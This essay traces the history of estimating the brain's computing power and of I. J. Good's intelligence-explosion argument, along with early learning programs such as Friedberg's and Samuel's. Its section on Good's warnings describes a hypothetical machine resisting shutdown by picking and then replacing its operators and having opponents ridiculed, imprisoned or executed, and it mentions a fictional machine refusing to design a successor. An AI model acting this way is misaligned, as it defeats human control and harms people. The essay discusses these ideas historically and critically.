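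Good was not certain about any of this, and he raised the best objection himself. The brain may perform far more operations than a machine would need, because neurons are unreliable. The brain keeps working when some of them die, so it must duplicate a good deal of its work. A machine with dependable components could avoid this duplication, and Good conceded that it was just possible that it would not have to be ultraparallel. If one reliable component could do the job of a thousand neurons, the shortfall in the simplest version of the calculation would drop from 5,000 to 5, and a few fast computers would be enough. Good could not tell how much of the brain's activity was duplication, and he fell back on arguing that leaving most of a machine's components idle is wasteful.

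Computer speeds rose more slowly than forecast. The Cray-1, released in 1976, ran at 80 million clock cycles a second, and ordinary processors reached a billion around 2000.

### Moravec's million KA10s

In his 1976 paper, which gave the measurement of the KA10's computing power described above, Moravec also estimated how far that machine fell short of a brain. He had a great advantage over Good because he knew how long a real vision program took to run.

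His first calculation starts with the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres, so he treated the eye as sending the brain a picture of a million points. Near the retina, thin layers of neurons perform simple operations on the whole picture, such as subtracting from each point the average brightness of its surroundings, which brings out edges. The visual part of the cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the neurons that perform one such operation. If all of it computes as intensively as the retina, each picture goes through a thousand operations. The eye handles ten pictures a second, so the total is 10,000 million-point operations a second.

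On the KA10, the same kind of operation took at least ten seconds for a picture of 256 by 256 points, even with carefully handwritten code and nobody else using the machine. This picture is a sixteenth of a million points, so a million points would take 160 seconds. The gap is therefore

10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million.

Moravec reasoned that a program, unlike nerve cells, need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. He therefore divided his estimate by ten and rounded it down to 100,000 KA10s for vision alone. The result depends most on his assumption that the cortex has a thousand layers of useful operations. Nobody had traced what the deeper layers do, and a hundred layers instead of a thousand would make the answer ten times smaller.

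For the brain as a whole he used compute power. He assumed that thinking happens in neurons and their connections, not in molecules inside the cells, and that evolution uses neurons reasonably efficiently. He also assumed that a neuron is simply firing or not firing, and can change about once a millisecond. Finally, he put the number of neurons at 40 billion. If each of them can switch independently, the brain has 2 to the power of 40 billion possible next states. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 40 billion, so the compute power is

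40 billion bits / 0.001 seconds = 40 trillion bits per second.

Moravec called this about a million times the maximum power of a KA10. By his own figures for the KA10, between 8.5 and 27 million bits per second, it was 1.5 to 4.7 million times.

He admitted that his assumptions were "not unassailable". Changing them one at a time shows which ones matter. The gaps in this table use the lower figure for the KA10, 8.5 million bits per second, except in the last row.

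| Change to the assumptions | Brain, in bits per second | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 trillion | 4.7 million |
| 100 billion neurons, as Moravec has it elsewhere in the paper | 100 trillion | 12 million |
| 5 billion neurons, Good's figure for the cortex | 5 trillion | 590,000 |
| The average neuron fires 10 times a second | 3.2 trillion | 380,000 |
| The average neuron fires once a second | 0.46 trillion | 54,000 |
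| Engineers rewire the KA10 for each task | 40 trillion | 40 |

The estimate depends more on how often neurons fire than on how many there are. A neuron that fires ten times a second is silent for 99 of every 100 milliseconds, so its next state is mostly predictable. By the longer version of Moravec's formula, it contributes 0.08 bits per millisecond instead of 1. Later measurements suggest that neurons in the cortex fire, on average, closer to once a second than a thousand times a second. The true figure would be lower still if neighbouring neurons tend to fire together, because the formula counts only independent changes.

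The last row weakens Moravec's estimate the most. He compared a brain whose wiring suits its job with a computer whose wiring suits no particular job. He calculated that a KA10 has about 100,000 switching devices, each able to change in a ten-millionth of a second. If engineers could reconnect them for every new task, the machine could process up to a trillion bits per second, only 40 times less than the brain. So most of the million-fold gap comes from using a general-purpose machine that works one instruction at a time. Moravec knew this, and replied that reconnecting the machine would take even longer than programming it. That was a fair answer in 1976, but it means his figure describes the computers of the time better than the brain.

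His two calculations agree less closely than they seem to. He first estimated that the visual system alone needed 1.6 million KA10s, then corrected this to 100,000, while his estimate for the whole brain was between 1.5 and 4.7 million. With the correction, the two agree only to within a factor of 50, and both depend on the assumption that neurons waste little of their capacity. Neither includes synapses, where some later authors thought most of the brain's computing happens.

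No reasonable change to Moravec's estimates would have made the KA10 a match for a brain that it had to simulate by ordinary programming. A million KA10s would have cost $500 billion, five times what Good estimated for artificial neurons. At 10 kilowatts each, they would have drawn 10,000 megawatts, the output of about ten large power stations, whereas Moravec put the brain at 40 watts. He expected cheap processors to do better. A million LSI-11s with extra memory would have cost a billion dollars in 1976, and he thought the price would fall to a million dollars in ten years. McCarthy disagreed that computing power was what AI lacked.

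### Later estimates, and when the hardware arrived

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the founding meeting of AI research in 1956, published a timetable. *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, a set of notes on his paper, gives his estimate that the hardware for a human-level machine would cost about $100,000 in 2005. Moravec, meanwhile, raised his own estimate.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec again started from the retina. Decades of work on robot vision had shown that a program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement, close to the 150 or so per point that the KA10 had needed in 1976. The retina makes about a million such detections in each of ten pictures a second, which takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS. This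 is 10¹⁴ instructions a second, a hundred times as many as a million KA10s could carry out.

Scaling by size is the weak step. In the same paper, Moravec says that the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain about 100 billion, so the brain has only a thousand times as many. Scaling by neurons gives a million MIPS, the same as in 1976. Retinal cells are tightly packed and much of the brain's volume is wiring, but scaling by volume assumes, without evidence, that the wiring computes.

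Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. The computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, or a thirtieth of his estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of a thirtieth. He had no separate evidence for that figure, though, and a brain of 10 million MIPS used with an efficiency of a third would fit the match equally well. For memory, he allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, which makes 100 million megabytes, or 8 × 10¹⁴ bits. This is near the top of the range that Turing had given, though Turing had thought the lower values more likely.

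In 1998 Hans Moravec estimated that one neuron was worth about 1,000 instructions a second. On that scale the KA10, which ran about 1 million instructions a second, matched a thousand neurons, a number he had called enough for slugs and worms in 1976.

The fastest computer of the late 1990s did about 1.5 trillion operations a second, according to Nick Bostrom's essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, and the US government had ordered one twice as fast for $94 million to look after its nuclear weapons. At that price, a computer matching Moravec's estimate of the brain's power would have cost about $3 billion. Moravec did not expect anyone to spend that much on a single artificial person when millions of real people were available, much as Bowden had said on television in 1962. Moravec thought human-like machines would make economic sense when the hardware cost about $1,000, which he predicted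 would happen in the 2020s.

The most thorough estimate since then is Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. He compared four methods. One counts the signals that cross synapses and assigns each a number of operations. Another scales up from parts of the brain whose work a program can reproduce, as Moravec did with the retina. The other two start from the energy the brain uses and from how much information its parts can exchange. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹. The millionfold gap between the two figures reflects how uncertain the subject still was.

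*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology, estimates that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second, whether the person is typing, playing a video game or solving a puzzle. The senses take in about a billion bits a second. The estimate for behaviour concerns a different quantity from Moravec's 40 trillion, which depends on the number of possible next states. A system can have an enormous number of these and still do very little that anyone would notice from outside. A machine may still need far more than 10 bits a second of computing, since choosing those few bits well may take a great deal of work.

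| Estimate | Amount | When computers reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950, storage for the imitation game | 10⁹ bits | by 1985, in the main memory of the Cray-2 |
| Moravec, 1976, a million KA10s | about 10¹² instructions a second | 1996, ASCI Red |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ instructions a second | 2005, Blue Gene/L |
| Carlsmith, 2020, probably enough | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2008, Roadrunner |
| Carlsmith, 2020, the high end | 10²¹ FLOP/s | about 17 million H100s at full speed |

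The table counts one FLOP as one instruction, which overstates what the later machines can do, because they reach their top speeds only on long runs of identical arithmetic. Still, supercomputers had passed Carlsmith's central figure twelve years before he published it. Moravec's date for cheap hardware also held up quite well. In 2025 a graphics card that cost about $2,000 could do roughly 100 trillion operations a second, which matches his 1998 estimate of what a mind needs, at twice the price he predicted.

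### The machine Good imagined

Good described his machine in enough detail to compare it with what people later built. It would join a very large neural network to an ordinary computer, as he had proposed in 1959, and would use a large, slow store of information. He suggested that tiny radio transmitters and receivers might replace the wires between neurons. Two neurons would be connected if they were tuned to nearly the same frequency, and reinforcement would improve the tuning.

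People would teach the machine as they would a child. In 1962 Good had proposed teaching it first by demonstration, with positive and negative reinforcement, and then by talking to it, also with reinforcement. He considered fluency in ordinary language essential, so that the teacher could teach quickly and the machine could later teach the teacher. He also thought that its builders might not need a detailed theory of meaning, because a network with correctly chosen parameters would largely handle meaning by itself.

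The large language models of the 2020s closely resemble what Good described. They are neural networks that work in ordinary language, and their developers train them partly on demonstrations and partly by reinforcement, rewarding the answers that people prefer. Many can also run ordinary programs and look things up. Good was also right that their builders would not need a theory of meaning, though he spent much of his paper on one.

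I. J. Good was wrong about where most of the learning would come from. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and reinforcement comes afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At twenty words to a statement, that is roughly a thousand times the ten million statements Good thought a person could learn in a lifetime. GPT-3 also had none of the senses and limbs he considered necessary for a machine that learns from experience.

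The answer to Good's question about parallel working lay somewhere between his two positions. Instead of building a separate device for each neuron, engineers stored a model's connections as numbers in memory. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. An AI chip has thousands of arithmetic units, each more than a million times as fast as a neuron, and each unit handles many connections in turn. These machines are parallel by Good's standards, but they also depend on the speed advantage that had made him doubt his price in 1962. Sharing the hardware among connections also made each one cheaper. Good's price of ten dollars for a neuron with a thousand synapses came to one cent per synapse. An H100 that costs $30,000 can hold about 80 billion one-byte connections, at less than a twenty-thousandth of a cent each.

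## The argument that machines would improve themselves

Good was willing to discuss a machine that might cost $100 billion because he expected it to design its successors, each better than the last. Others had already come close to this idea. In 1948 von Neumann worked out how a machine could build machines more complicated than itself, and in 1951 Turing predicted on the radio that thinking machines would soon surpass people. Good seems to have been the first to argue, in 1959, that a machine able to design better machines would set off an explosion of further improvements.

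### Von Neumann's threshold

A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. Von Neumann thought most people would expect the same of machines in general, since a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it and the equipment to carry out that description. If machines could only build machines simpler than themselves, their descendants would soon be unable to build anything. But animals and plants have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods evolution has produced more complicated organisms.

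In his 1948 lecture, von Neumann described a machine that escapes the decline. It floats in a reservoir with a large supply of about a dozen kinds of simple parts, and it has three sections:

- a constructor, which reads a description of any machine and assembles that machine from the floating parts
- a copier, which duplicates any description
- a control, which switches the constructor and the copier on and off in the right order

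Suppose the machine carries a description of its three sections. The control has the constructor build a second machine from the description, then has the copier duplicate the description. The control puts the duplicate into the new machine, which it then releases. The new machine is complete and can do the same. The machine uses the description both as instructions to follow and as an object to copy, so the description does not have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever.

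Von Neumann then added a further device, F, to the description, so that the machine builds F as well as a copy of itself. If an accident changes the description of F, the machine's offspring still reproduce but build something different, much as a mutation changes what a living cell makes. A line of machines could therefore come to build things that its first member could not.

In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, von Neumann said that a machine with fewer than some minimum number of parts can only build simpler machines. A machine above that minimum can build others that are its equals or superiors, and the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He guessed that the minimum was in the millions for parts as simple as his, but he had no good estimate. He also said that the idea would stay vague until someone properly defined complication, by which he meant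 how difficult and involved an object's tasks can be. He used the number of parts only as a crude stand-in. Burks edited the lectures after von Neumann's death and published them in 1966 in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*.

The machine in von Neumann's lectures builds from a description but cannot devise a better one, so improvements have to come from accidents, most of which are fatal. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* treats the threshold as the minimum complexity for evolution by natural selection, which fits the lectures better than reading them as an early forecast of the intelligence explosion. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, von Neumann also had practical hopes and saw reproduction and evolution as a way to get complex automata that could solve real problems.

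The computers of 1949 were far too small and unreliable to improve themselves. Von Neumann considered a computer with 5,000 vacuum tubes, each switching 100,000 times a second, that had to run for about seven hours between errors. Its tubes would switch about 10¹³ times in that time, so on average a tube could fail only once in 10¹³ operations, and he doubted that real tubes were that good. A computer with a million times as many equally reliable tubes would make about fifty errors a second. Living things survive because they work around their faults, whereas engineers of the time stopped the machine and looked for the broken part. Von Neumann thought it possible that engineers were already near the limit of what they could build without a new theory, though he added that statements like this can sound ridiculous five years later.

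### Learning, selection and the Dartmouth proposal

Turing expected machines to overtake people by a simpler route. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, Turing (1951) said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He thought people should expect them to take control at some stage. He did not say that the machines would redesign themselves. In his account they pull ahead because they go on learning after a human being would have died, which gives them a steady advantage more than an explosive one.

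In 1952 the American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who had commented on von Neumann's lecture in 1948, wrote that if a machine that builds machines can also learn, it could make others better adapted to their environment. Improvement would then no longer depend on accidents, since the parent could put what it had learned into the design of its offspring. This was very close to Good's argument, but McCulloch was describing adaptation to an environment and did not say that the offspring would be better designers.

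W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, addressed the common objection that a machine cannot be cleverer than the person who made it. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), he treated solving a problem as selecting the right answer from a large number of possible ones. A person only needs to say what would count as an answer. The machine can then produce possibilities at random, test them and keep those that pass. It makes far more selections than its designer ever did, much as a crane lifts more than its driver could. The method needs a quick and easy test. Checking whether a number solves an equation is quick, but someone may have to build a new computer to find out whether its design is any good.

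In 1955 McCarthy, Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories proposed the summer meeting at Dartmouth College that is usually taken as the start of AI research. Self-improvement was one of their seven topics. They thought a truly intelligent machine would probably do things best described as self-improvement, and that some existing schemes for this deserved study. They gave the topic only a few lines and did not discuss what would happen if a machine kept improving.

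### How Good argued for an explosion

In his 1959 report on perceptrons, Good defined learning for an organisation that has an aim and a procedure for trying to achieve it. The organisation learns if it changes the procedure in response to experience in a way that tends to improve it. The method of changing the procedure is itself a procedure, which Good called a procedure of type II. An organisation that improves this method is doing type II learning, and there are higher types. A checkers program that adjusts its play after each game is learning in the ordinary sense. If it also gets better at choosing its adjustments, it is doing type II learning.

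Near the end of the report, he wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. He predicted that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology and that people would no longer need to work.

Good also thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a critical size. If so, there would be only a short time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He valued the work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt. He turned out to be wrong about the critical size. Programs that played chess and did algebra were useful decades before any machine could design a computer by itself, so the transition has been long.

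Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good explained why he thought most of the work lay in the early stages. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but only about a million of those years were in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which cannot play draughts. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much, but adding another small percentage to the cost would be enough for "the baby Newton and better". People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

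Good's choice to start with the lizard is surprising, since computers already played draughts. He seems to have recognised that a program can do well at something adults find hard while lacking abilities that every animal has. His argument from evolution is weak, though, because how long evolution took is a poor guide to how hard something is to build. Evolution has no goal, and most of those billions of years may have gone into traits that have little to do with intelligence.

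By 1965 the argument had the form in which people usually quote it. Good did not number his steps, but it needs four claims:

1. People can build a machine with the intellect of an ordinary human being.
2. For about twice the cost, they can build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine does it better than any person.
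4. The machine can therefore design a better machine, which can design a better one again, and so on.

Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. The first claim follows from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, provided that designing a machine takes only thought, but the other two depend on facts about the world.

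### What twice the money would buy

Bowden objected that human brains are easier to make. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but replied that Bowden had overlooked what happens at double the cost. This answers the objection only if doubling the cost would produce an ultraintelligent machine, which Good called "fairly probable" without giving a calculation. His estimate of the extra cost had risen from a small percentage in 1962 to 100 percent in 1965.

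Animals provide mixed evidence on whether larger brains are cleverer. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec gives chimpanzees a third of the human brain size and gorillas a half. Humans invented computers with brains two or three times as large as theirs, which gives Good's argument some support. But elephants have brains about six times as large as ours and killer whales about seven times, and neither has built anything comparable. Good had read that whales have about three times as many neurons as people, and he suggested, perhaps as a joke, that some of them might be ultraintelligent. The comparison is loose, because large bodies need large brains to run them and because whales have no hands, so they could not make a computer however clever they were.

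Exceptional scientists don't have brains twice the usual size, so the way Newton's brain worked probably set him apart. Doubling the budget for a machine would reliably buy a second machine or a faster one, but not necessarily one that worked in a better way. The result would be like having two ordinary engineers, or one who thinks twice as fast, which would be useful but not ultraintelligent by Good's definition.

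Good himself raised a further difficulty in a note to the 1962 essay. A brain with more than a certain number of neurons might be impossible to organise and become "mentally unbalanced", just as companies and countries can grow too large. This would explain why genius seems close to madness and why people are not more intelligent. He preferred other explanations. Geniuses and madmen have often been badly treated in childhood, and intelligence may be limited because smaller neurons would have too much noise in their signals or because a larger head might make a person top-heavy. These limits on human brains would not apply to a machine. Nobody in 1962 could tell which explanation was right, and Good cited a warning from R. A. Fairthorne that experiments on small artificial networks might be very misleading about large ones.

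Good considered it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but he took seriously the possibility that it did. In that case, machines would be superb at retrieving information and would write music and poetry very fast, but most of it would seem uninspired beside the work of gifted people. The main hope for an explosion in the sciences and arts would be to breed human geniuses, who he thought might find a way past the ceiling. An editor of the book added that some problems might be so difficult that even an excellent machine would take a very long time over them.

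Minsky was more confident. In a 1966 *Scientific American* article, he wrote that rapid evolution would begin once people had written programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement. In a passage quoted in *The Mind of the Machine*, he rejected the idea that machines might come close to human intelligence and get no further. This is a reasonable argument against a limit at exactly the human level, since nothing about the human brain suggests that it is the best possible brain, but it does not rule out a slightly higher limit.

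### Would each machine design a better one?

Good had read a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment until it was altogether different, and a selfish machine would have no reason to object to that. But if large brains are hard to organise, adding equipment would cause that very problem. Good therefore could not use this answer and also assume that the organisation problem would force machines to start afresh with a new design.

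A more serious gap in the argument is that Good's definition compares the ultraintelligent machine with any single person, however clever. No single person could have designed the IBM 7090 or made its transistors, which took the work of thousands of people and depended on earlier discoveries by many others. A machine that outdid each of these people separately might still design computers more slowly than all of them together. Good gave a partial answer in 1962, when he wrote that machines could communicate so closely that several would act as one, without the delays of speech in a human committee. This might work with enough machines, but someone would have to pay for as many as it took to match a whole industry.

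Even an excellent designer may find that each improvement is harder than the one before. Suppose that the first machine takes two years to design its successor, and that every new machine works twice as fast as its predecessor. What happens next depends on how much harder the work becomes each time:

| How many times harder each design is than the last | Time for the fifth design | Time for the first ten designs |
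|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.6 years | 7.5 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 20 years |
| 3 | 10 years | 227 years |

In the top row, each design takes less time than the one before, and the total time stays under eight years however many designs there are. In the bottom row, the machines keep improving but there is no explosion. Good wrote about the increase in ability but left out the increase in difficulty, so he had no grounds for writing "unquestionably".

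Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chip density doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling took about 15 percent more research than the last. If machines did the research, the pace would therefore increase as long as each doubling made them more than about 15 percent better at it. That threshold is low, which supports Good's argument. But the calculation leaves out the factories and experiments that chip research also needs, which would not speed up just because the researchers did.

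Hardware mattered most for the first of Good's claims, that people can build a machine with an ordinary human intellect. It also limited how fast such a machine could design anything. Moravec estimated that the PDP-10 had about a millionth of the brain's computing power. If a program needed as much computing as a brain does, the PDP-10 would take eleven and a half days to do one second's thinking. At that speed, an AI laboratory in 1976 could not have set off an intelligence explosion even with a perfect program. If thinking needs much less computing than the brain uses, the delay shrinks in proportion. Hardware has little to do with whether large minds are hard to organise, or with how quickly design problems get harder.

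### Good's case for paying, and his warnings

Good also used keynes, his unit of £100,000 million, to value the machine. He thought a million keynes, or a "megakeynes", might not be extravagant, because the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He thought people might put up a thousandth of a keynes. If the machine was worth a megakeynes, spending that much was worthwhile even at odds of a billion to one against success. If it was worth only one keynes, the odds had to be no worse than a thousand to one.

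However, Good also wrote that the value might be positive or negative, because the machine might make the human race redundant. This uncertainty matters much more to his calculation than any error in the size of the prize. Suppose a bad outcome would be as bad as a good one would be good. If 60 percent of successful projects turned out well, the expected value would be a fifth of a megakeynes, which would still justify the cost. If only 40 percent did, it would be better to spend nothing, and better still to stop other people from trying. Good opened the 1965 paper by saying that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, but a reader who thought the bad outcome more likely could use the same arithmetic to argue against building one.

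I. J. Good wrote as early as 1959 that an explosion in machine intelligence might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In 1962 he wanted there to be only one such machine eventually, under United Nations control, so that machines would not come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to link themselves. In 1965 he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

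In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good wanted people to start an association to deal with the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine. Even if the chance of one arriving soon was small, he argued, the effects would be so large that it was not too early to think about them. He hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Some had suggested being ready to switch off the machine's power. Good replied, in a passage that lukeprog quotes, that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who did not fear for their jobs. It could then replace them with robots, have its opponents ridiculed, and if necessary have them imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people must keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians.

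This goes well beyond the 1959 remark about giving machines the right aim, because it explains why a bad aim would be hard to correct. At each step in the story, the machine only has to give advice that people choose to follow. But Good did not explain how an aim would survive a long series of redesigns, and his solution for the selfish machine, letting it improve itself out of all recognition, makes this harder. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that he suspected "survival" in the opening sentence of the 1965 paper should be replaced by "extinction".

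### Moravec's faster start

Good expected that for a long time before the first ultraintelligent machine, people and computers working closely together would do the best intellectual work. He recalled the mathematician Max Newman's 1946 suggestion that mathematicians might use a computer as "rough paper". A chess player could already work with a computer in a similar way, since the machine did routine calculations quickly and accurately while the player had more imagination. Good hoped that by 1980 such partnerships would impress people enough to bring in large grants, but he did not think they would begin the intelligence explosion.

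Moravec argued in 1976 that improvement did not have to wait for a machine as clever as a person. According to him, brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, but computers were too slow to run them, so researchers looked for clever shortcuts that might not exist. With enough computing power, they could program several then impractical methods, compare them by experiment, and learn from the results. Compilers could do much more work to produce efficient code, and programs such as MACSYMA, which did algebra for mathematicians, would help with the theory. Each gain would improve the tools that had produced it, and he expected the early systems to be "inefficient kludges busily contributing to their own improvement".

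He compared this with aviation. It is extremely difficult to design an aeroplane that has barely enough power to fly, but with enough power "a shingle will fly", and engineers can learn afterwards to make it fly well.

Moravec also considered how design work grows with complexity. Finding the best arrangement of components usually means examining a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the number of components. Twenty yes-or-no choices give more than a million combinations. If designers split the problem into four groups of five choices and can test each group separately, they have only 4 × 32, or 128, combinations to try, plus some work in fitting the groups together. The result uses more components and is less efficient than the best possible design, but they finish it much sooner. He argued that evolution also worked this way, building from proteins to cells to organs.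 Fast, cheap hardware therefore makes it easier to accept wasteful designs and move on to the next stage. This part of the argument for self-improvement depends most directly on hardware.

Compilers also show where self-improvement can stop. A compiler is a program, so a programmer can write a better one and use it to compile itself, which makes it run faster. Compiling itself again produces the same program, so there is no further gain until someone has another idea. By Moravec's figures, an interpreted program used only about a hundredth of a user's share of the PDP-10. A perfect compiler could recover that factor of a hundred once, but the user's share would still be about 40 million times below his estimate for the brain. Better problem-solving methods might have saved more, but he was relying mainly on cheaper processors to close the gap.

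### Machines that speed up their own making

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works much as Moravec proposed. A language model suggests changes to a program, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. It also resembles Ashby's amplifier, because people supply the test and the machine selects. DeepMind used it on the software that trains Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve relies on. AlphaEvolve made one important calculation 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

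A machine has helped to make its own successor, as Good said it would, although people chose the problem and decided what to do with the answer. At 1 percent per round, doubling the speed would take about 70 rounds. AlphaEvolve could make this improvement because a computer can time a program in seconds. Much of AI research has no such quick test, and a researcher may have to train a large model to find out whether an idea works.

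Measuring how much AI helps with less well-defined work is harder. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI tools for each task. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. Later tools are much more capable, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how AI affects programmers now. The programmers' mistake is still a reason to distrust researchers' own impressions of how much AI has sped up their work.

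## Early programs that were meant to learn or improve themselves

Compilers and algebra programs helped people write better programs, but some researchers wanted a program that would make the improvements itself. In 1962, Good wrote about the social effects of AI and noted that some programs, including ones by Richard Friedberg and Arthur Samuel, already used reinforcement, which makes whatever led to success more likely to happen again. He thought the method might work much better in a machine built more like a brain.

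### Friedberg's machine

Friedberg, a student at Harvard Medical School, ran his experiments on an IBM 704 in Poughkeepsie, New York, in the summer of 1957, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*. He argued that before a machine could translate languages or direct an organisation, either people had to understand the activity exactly enough to spell out every step, or the machine had to be able to do it without exact instructions.

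To try the latter, he made the 704 simulate a very simple computer called Herman, together with a Teacher and a Learner. Herman ran programs of 64 instructions. In one task, described in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* by Minsky (1961), it had to read two bits from storage and write a 1 in a certain place if both were 1, and otherwise a 0. The machine worked in a cycle:

1. The Learner put an instruction in each of the 64 places, at first at random.
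2. Herman ran the program.
3. The Teacher reported only whether the answer was right.
4. After a success, the Learner gave credit to every instruction in the program, which made each one more likely to appear in the same place again.
5. The Learner changed an instruction, and the cycle began again.

Herman learned a few extremely simple tasks. The conference paper *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959) reports that the machine made several hundred thousand errors on one of them before its first success. Minsky estimated that Herman took about a thousand times as long as random search, meaning a search that replaces all 64 instructions with new random ones after each failure. If both figures describe the same task, random search would have solved it in a few hundred attempts.

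A learning method can do worse than guessing if its steps are too small. After one change, 63 of the 64 instructions are the same as in the program that just failed, so the new program usually fails in the same way, whereas each random guess is a different program. Minsky called this problem the "mesa" phenomenon, after the flat-topped hills of the American Southwest, because you can't tell from small steps on level ground which way is up.

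Friedberg's scheme made learning even harder by scoring each instruction more or less independently of the others. An instruction that copies a bit to place 12 is useful only if another instruction later reads place 12. Minsky called the general difficulty the credit-assignment problem. A chess program may make a million small decisions in a game, and a win does not show which of them deserve credit.

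The conference paper also considered a harder task, in which a program must do both A and B and has one chance in 300,000 of doing each. The chance that it does both is one in 90 billion, so a machine that gets credit only for the complete job needs 300,000 times as long as it would for one task. The paper estimated this at perhaps a million hours of computer time, which is 114 years and would cost $250 million at the 704's price of about $250 an hour. If the Teacher could report on A and B separately, the job would take only twice as long as a single task.

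Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, tried to speed up the process. They changed how the machine generated programs and gave credit, and started it off with a few useful instructions. With these changes it did only a little worse than chance. Machines they ran without the scoring mechanism did worse, so they concluded that grading individual instructions can help a machine learn. Minsky thought each change had helped only by making the search more random, and he wanted to see a result better than chance before calling it learning. His objection seems right, since outperforming another method is weak evidence of learning when both do worse than chance.

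Friedberg and his colleagues had a clearer success when they split a problem into parts and solved the parts in order of difficulty. Minsky pointed out that this experiment used no reinforcement. Friedberg told the Crimson that he was about as close to his ultimate goal as the first person to notice that paper sticks to a comb was to discovering radio.

### Samuel's checkers player

Samuel avoided much of the credit problem by finding a signal that arrived at every move instead of at the end of the game. His program, which he described in 1959, also ran on the 704. It looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and worked back to the present on the assumption that each player would choose the move with the best score for that player. The score was a weighted sum:

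score = *w*₁*t*₁ + *w*₂*t*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*t*₁₆

Each *t* measured one feature of the position, such as control of the centre or the number of available moves, and each *w* was the weight the program gave to that feature. Samuel wrote 38 such terms. The formula used 16 at a time, and the program kept the other 22 in reserve.

Suppose that the formula gives the present position a score of 10, but that looking ahead and working back gives 16. The look-ahead score is usually more reliable because it takes some of the coming moves into account. The difference of 6, which Samuel called Delta, suggests that the formula undervalues the position. Features that count in the program's favour here should therefore have more weight, and features that count against it should have less. Samuel's program kept a running average for each term:

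new average = (1 − 1/*N*) × old average + (1/*N*) × *Z*

*Z* is +1 when the term and Delta have the same sign and −1 when they have opposite signs. Terms with high averages got large weights. Minsky admired how Samuel chose *N*, which started at 16 and doubled in stages to 256, so that the averages changed quickly while the program had learned little and settled down later. A term that repeatedly had the lowest average went to the back of the reserve list, and the term at the front replaced it.

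The program played against itself. One copy, Alpha, adjusted its formula after each move, while the other, Beta, kept the same formula throughout the game. If Alpha won, Beta took over its formula. If Alpha lost three times, the program set the weight of Alpha's most important term to zero. This large, arbitrary change was meant to move the formula off a mesa, where small adjustments could not improve it.

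Samuel gave the piece advantage, which measures who has more pieces left, a fixed weight that the program could not change. Without this fixed term, the formula could have made its scores more consistent by drifting towards zero for every position, and the program would have learned nothing about winning.

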